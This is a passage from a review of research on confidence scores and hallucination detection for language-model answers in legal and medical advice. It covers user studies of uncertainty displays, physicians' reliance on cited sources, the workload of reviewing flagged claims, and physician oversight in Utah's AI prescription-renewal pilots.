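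The rate doesn't measure calibration, as John and colleagues acknowledge. It depends heavily on accuracy, which is why ChatGPT has the lowest rate despite the highest average confidence. It also ignores confidence scores below 9. A service that always gave its confidence as 8 would have a rate of zero even if it were wrong every time, while one that always gave 10 and was right 95% of the time would have a rate of 5%.

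Comparing confidence with accuracy is more informative, though the comparison is rough because the services never received a definition of the scale. If Meta AI's average confidence of 9.1 means 91% and covers all 60 disputes, it was overconfident by about 23 percentage points, since 68% of its verdicts were right. On the same assumptions, the gap was about 11 points for Perplexity and 6 for ChatGPT.

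Ten of the disputes concerned a 2018 amendment that made it easier to have a court enforce a contract directly. ChatGPT got 70% of these right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. John and colleagues suggest that the services may have learned more from the large volume of older judgments than from the new statute. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because each service got only one more dispute wrong here than in the previous group of ten, which covered damages and contract terms. The researchers say that they can't establish the cause.

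One of the ten disputes shows the problem with demanding a firm answer on unsettled law. In 2022, India's Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that judgment in 2024. The marking scheme therefore required an answer that recognised the current position. Meta AI treated the question as settled, with a confidence of 10. However, the prompt had told it to act as a senior judge and give a "definitive verdict", which discouraged the caution that the marking scheme rewarded. John and colleagues accept that the prompt may have raised confidence. In another dispute, Perplexity made up a seven-day period for putting things right, when the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice.

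The team also surveyed 380 Indian law students, of whom 79% said they had come across a fake case citation from an AI tool. Students who had seen several fakes rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Bad experiences may have made students more careful, but careful students are also more likely to notice fakes. Despite the paper's title, the students never saw the services' answers to the 60 disputes, so the survey can't show whether they would have recognised the confident errors.

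### The missing tests

Published tests of semantic entropy, claim-level scores or conformal filtering on legal advice or memos are hard to find, and none of the four studies above includes one. In their survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that legal hallucination has "not yet been systematically evaluated". Demir cites two benchmarks published since then for detecting legal hallucinations. One of them works claim by claim, so it could supply labels for testing claim-level confidence.

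The survey also lists ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, among the common ways of marking open-ended legal answers. It would be a poor basis for judging confidence, since a program using it could accept "The landlord has 30 days" as correct when the reference answer is 14 days.

One apparent exception is Dang's doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Understanding Hallucinations in Legal Language Models* (2025), which reports good results for semantic entropy on two sets of legal questions. Its figures are not usable as evidence, because captions elsewhere in the thesis describe results as "hypothetical" or "fabricated data". The thesis also describes one question set as coming from commercial contracts in one place and from court cases in another. Even reliable figures would cover short questions with a known answer, which are much easier to mark than advice.

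Conformal filtering would need many labelled answers if its guarantee had to hold separately for each combination of place and subject. At an error rate of 10%, each combination requires at least nine labelled answers, so a service that covered ten subjects in each of the 50 US states would need at least 4,500. Lawyers would have to check every claim in each answer. An error rate of 5% would raise the minimum to 9,500 answers. Some of the labels would become outdated whenever a state changed its law.

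Claim-level scores could go wrong in a different way on the deposit answer. Suppose all ten sampled answers give the landlord 30 days because most of the training text is older than the change to 14, and six of the ten say that faded paint is ordinary wear. Claim E then scores 1.0 and claim G scores 0.6. A filter with a cut-off of 0.7 would keep the outdated deadline and delete the point that decides the dispute. A reply that corrected E, kept G and explained that lawyers could disagree about G would help the tenant more. To measure how often filtering causes this error, researchers would need advice written for stated places and dates, with lawyers checking the citations and several voting separately on each contestable claim.

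## Experiments with users and practice in deployed services

A confidence score helps the warfarin patient only if someone acts on it sensibly. The patient might look up the claim marked as doubtful, or might see a score beside every claim and decide that none of them needs further checking.

### Showing doubt at different levels of detail

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how 192 people in the US responded to such scores. Nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of replies GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half of the replies were wrong. Before answering, people could open the links in the reply or search the web.

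The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One group saw only the reply. A second saw the reply and a bar showing a single uncertainty score. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The fourth saw the reply with its doubtful words shaded red.

| Display | Accepted the AI's right answers | Accepted its wrong answers | Accuracy |
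|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning diagram | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, the only statistically significant change in agreement. People accepted more of the AI's right answers but also more of its wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

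When a few words in a reply are shaded red, readers may assume the rest is correct. The shading was based on token probabilities, so it could also mark a word where only the phrasing was uncertain, such as "usually" in claim B, and leave the invented ibuprofen dose in claim C unmarked.

The reasoning diagram affected checking more than agreement. People who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no score, and they also opened fewer links. The size of the drop in links is unclear, because the paper's figures conflict. In the main comparison it is from 56% to 32%, but in a later breakdown the diagram's figures are 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which can't average 32%. The researchers suspect that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources.

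These results don't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each display had its own graphics and the shading used a different kind of score from the other two. The researchers also kept the overconfidence typical of current models in the scores, so better scores might have helped more. The questions were hard even with careful checking. One participant, who reported verifying answers through web searches and felt very confident, got only half the questions right.

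### A hedge beside a citation

A plain "I'm not sure, but" may be better at prompting people to check an answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) describes a pilot with only six participants, who decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to trivia questions. Half the answers were right. Some began with the hedge, and each had a citation that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it.

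Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the unhedged ones. When the citation was unrelated to the answer, they accepted 50% of the hedged answers and 60% of the unhedged ones. When it supported the answer, they accepted 57% and 63%. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the hedge reduces acceptance mainly when the citation doesn't match the answer. But each condition had 60 answers, so the hedge reduced acceptance by six answers when the citation was unrelated and by four when it supported the answer. Their conclusion is based on that difference of two answers.

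Opening the source seemed to matter more. People who opened it accepted 58% of answers with a supporting citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. However, the totals imply that people who did not open it accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation and only about 62% of those with a supporting one. They had no obvious reason to prefer unrelated citations, so there may be an error in the data. An answer with a bad citation may also still be right, so rejecting it doesn't necessarily mean catching an error.

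### Deciding what to check first

Readers seldom have time to check all of a long reply. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 young adults to prepare a chatbot's reply for a teammate and allowed them only five checks per reply. Each person did this with two displays. One labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, ranked specific points to check, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to verify it.

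With the labels, people spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text without errors, compared with 0.13 with the ranked list. The whole task took 29 minutes with the labels and 22 with the list. People's verdicts on the points they checked were right 62.5% of the time with the labels and 72.5% with the list, but this difference was not statistically significant. The list therefore helped people choose what to check, but there is little evidence that it helped them judge those points correctly.

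Six participants worried that the list broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Such a reader could easily miss an error that the model repeats every time, because a list based on disagreement would leave it unmarked. The experiment had no version without scores, so it can't show whether the sentence labels were better than no labels.

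### How physicians respond to apparent evidence

More is known about the effect of citations than about the effect of confidence scores. Trials that show clinicians a confidence score for each claim in a long answer are hard to find. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) mentions a small study in which radiologists' trust in a program for classifying breast lesions depended mainly on how certain its prediction was.

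Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

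The changes depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported the AI.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Following the sources was reasonable, because the AI was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians found support in them, compared with 66% of the others. But it also made the physicians easy to mislead when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The citations may not be the whole cause, since physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, and no group saw the answers without sources.

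A tenant's lawyer could make the same mistake with a real case that appears to support claim F, about ordinary wear. The lawyer would then have to weigh a low confidence score against a citation that looks sound.

Other physicians barely respond to AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists accepted correct advice in only 10% of cases where they had been wrong (139 of 1,384), and resisted wrong advice in 86% of cases where they had been right (487 of 569). For physicians like these, the main problem is getting them to use good advice. A review of many such experiments, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), found that wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance, though in some studies experts were less likely to follow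 it.

### The cost of reviewing flagged claims

Suppose a clinic's chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 20% of the true ones, so it flags 230 claims, 40 of them false and 190 true. A pharmacist who checks only the flagged claims reads 77% fewer, but about five in six flags are false alarms, and 10 false claims reach patients unchecked.

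As the chatbot improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the claims the detector flags. In the table, the detector stays the same and only the number of false claims changes.

| False claims per 1,000 | Claims flagged | False claims among them | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 320 | 160 | 40 |
| 50 | 230 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 206 | 8 | 2 |

With the best chatbot, the pharmacist reads about 26 flagged claims for every error found. The pharmacist could easily start approving claims without much thought.

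Real detectors may also be worse than this invented one, which has an AUROC of 0.88 if the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. The best scores in the largest claim-level benchmark have AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80. At 0.75, a detector that caught the same 40 false claims would also flag about 430 true ones, so the pharmacist would have to check nearly half of the chatbot's claims.

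A clinic that holds back a whole reply whenever the detector flags any claim in it would save even less work. If flags are independent, a clinic using the original detector would hold back 65% of replies with four claims and more than 99% of those with 25. Real flags probably cluster in certain replies, which would lower these figures.

Finally, the pharmacist has to recognise the errors. A pharmacist who spots 70% of the 40 false claims on the flagged list corrects 28. The other 12 reach patients, along with the 10 that the detector missed, so the clinic removes just over half of the original 50.

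### A note-writing service that reviews everything

Abridge sells software that turns a recorded medical appointment into a clinical note. According to Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* (August 2025), a specially trained model checks each claim in the draft against the transcript. A second system then corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. The clinician who saw the patient reviews every finished note, regardless of how the model scored its claims.

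The company grades unsupported claims by how far the transcript supports them and how much harm they could do. A slight error in a dose therefore counts as more serious than a harmless slip, a distinction missing from most of the benchmarks above. The company checks claims against the conversation rather than medical fact, so an accurate note can record a patient's remark that a friend takes ibuprofen with warfarin safely.

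Abridge reports that its system caught 97% of unsupported claims in an internal test with more than 10,000 realistic appointments, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. It gives no false-alarm rate or calibration results. A detector that flagged every claim would catch 100%, so the 97% doesn't show how useful the warnings are. For example, among 950 true claims, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 19 needless warnings, and a 40% rate would produce 380. Some test claims were also deliberate alterations of correct ones, which may be easier or harder to catch than natural errors.

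### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

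Cases that go to a physician at any stage include those with prescriptions that don't match a national database, those with conflicting information, and those that the patient or pharmacist asks a physician to review. The system must also refer cases whose "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't specify the thresholds or how the system measures complexity. The list of medicines includes ibuprofen but not warfarin, so a patient who takes warfarin and asks for more ibuprofen would depend on the system's check for drug interactions.

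Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with its AI's approvals and refusals, but none of the performance measures listed for the three stages covers calibration. The company says that its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That agreement rate doesn't measure whether the system could identify the other 3% as doubtful. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September.

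The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing medicines without assessment may stay on outdated treatment. Such cases would be hard to detect with a confidence score, because a renewal can be correct even when the long-term treatment is wrong. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied in April that a physician was still approving every renewal before it went out. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that incidents reported so far, judged against supervising clinicians' decisions, ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

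A second Utah pilot, which lets Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for acne, also loosens review as the number of patients grows. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's contract forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output, which gives the company a reason to catch errors even after routine review is reduced (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

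Counting patients is simple and easy to audit, but it gives limited assurance about rare errors. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). If most of those patients took common medicines, the count would also give little assurance about uncommon ones. Nonalgorithmic describes the 250 as applying to each group of medicines, which would be safer, but the agreement sets a single total for all patients.

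The later samples are weaker still. If one renewal in a month is dangerous, a random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it. Physicians could also review the cases the system scores as most doubtful, which would catch more errors if the scores are reasonably accurate. They would still need the random sample to measure how often the system is wrong when it reports high confidence.
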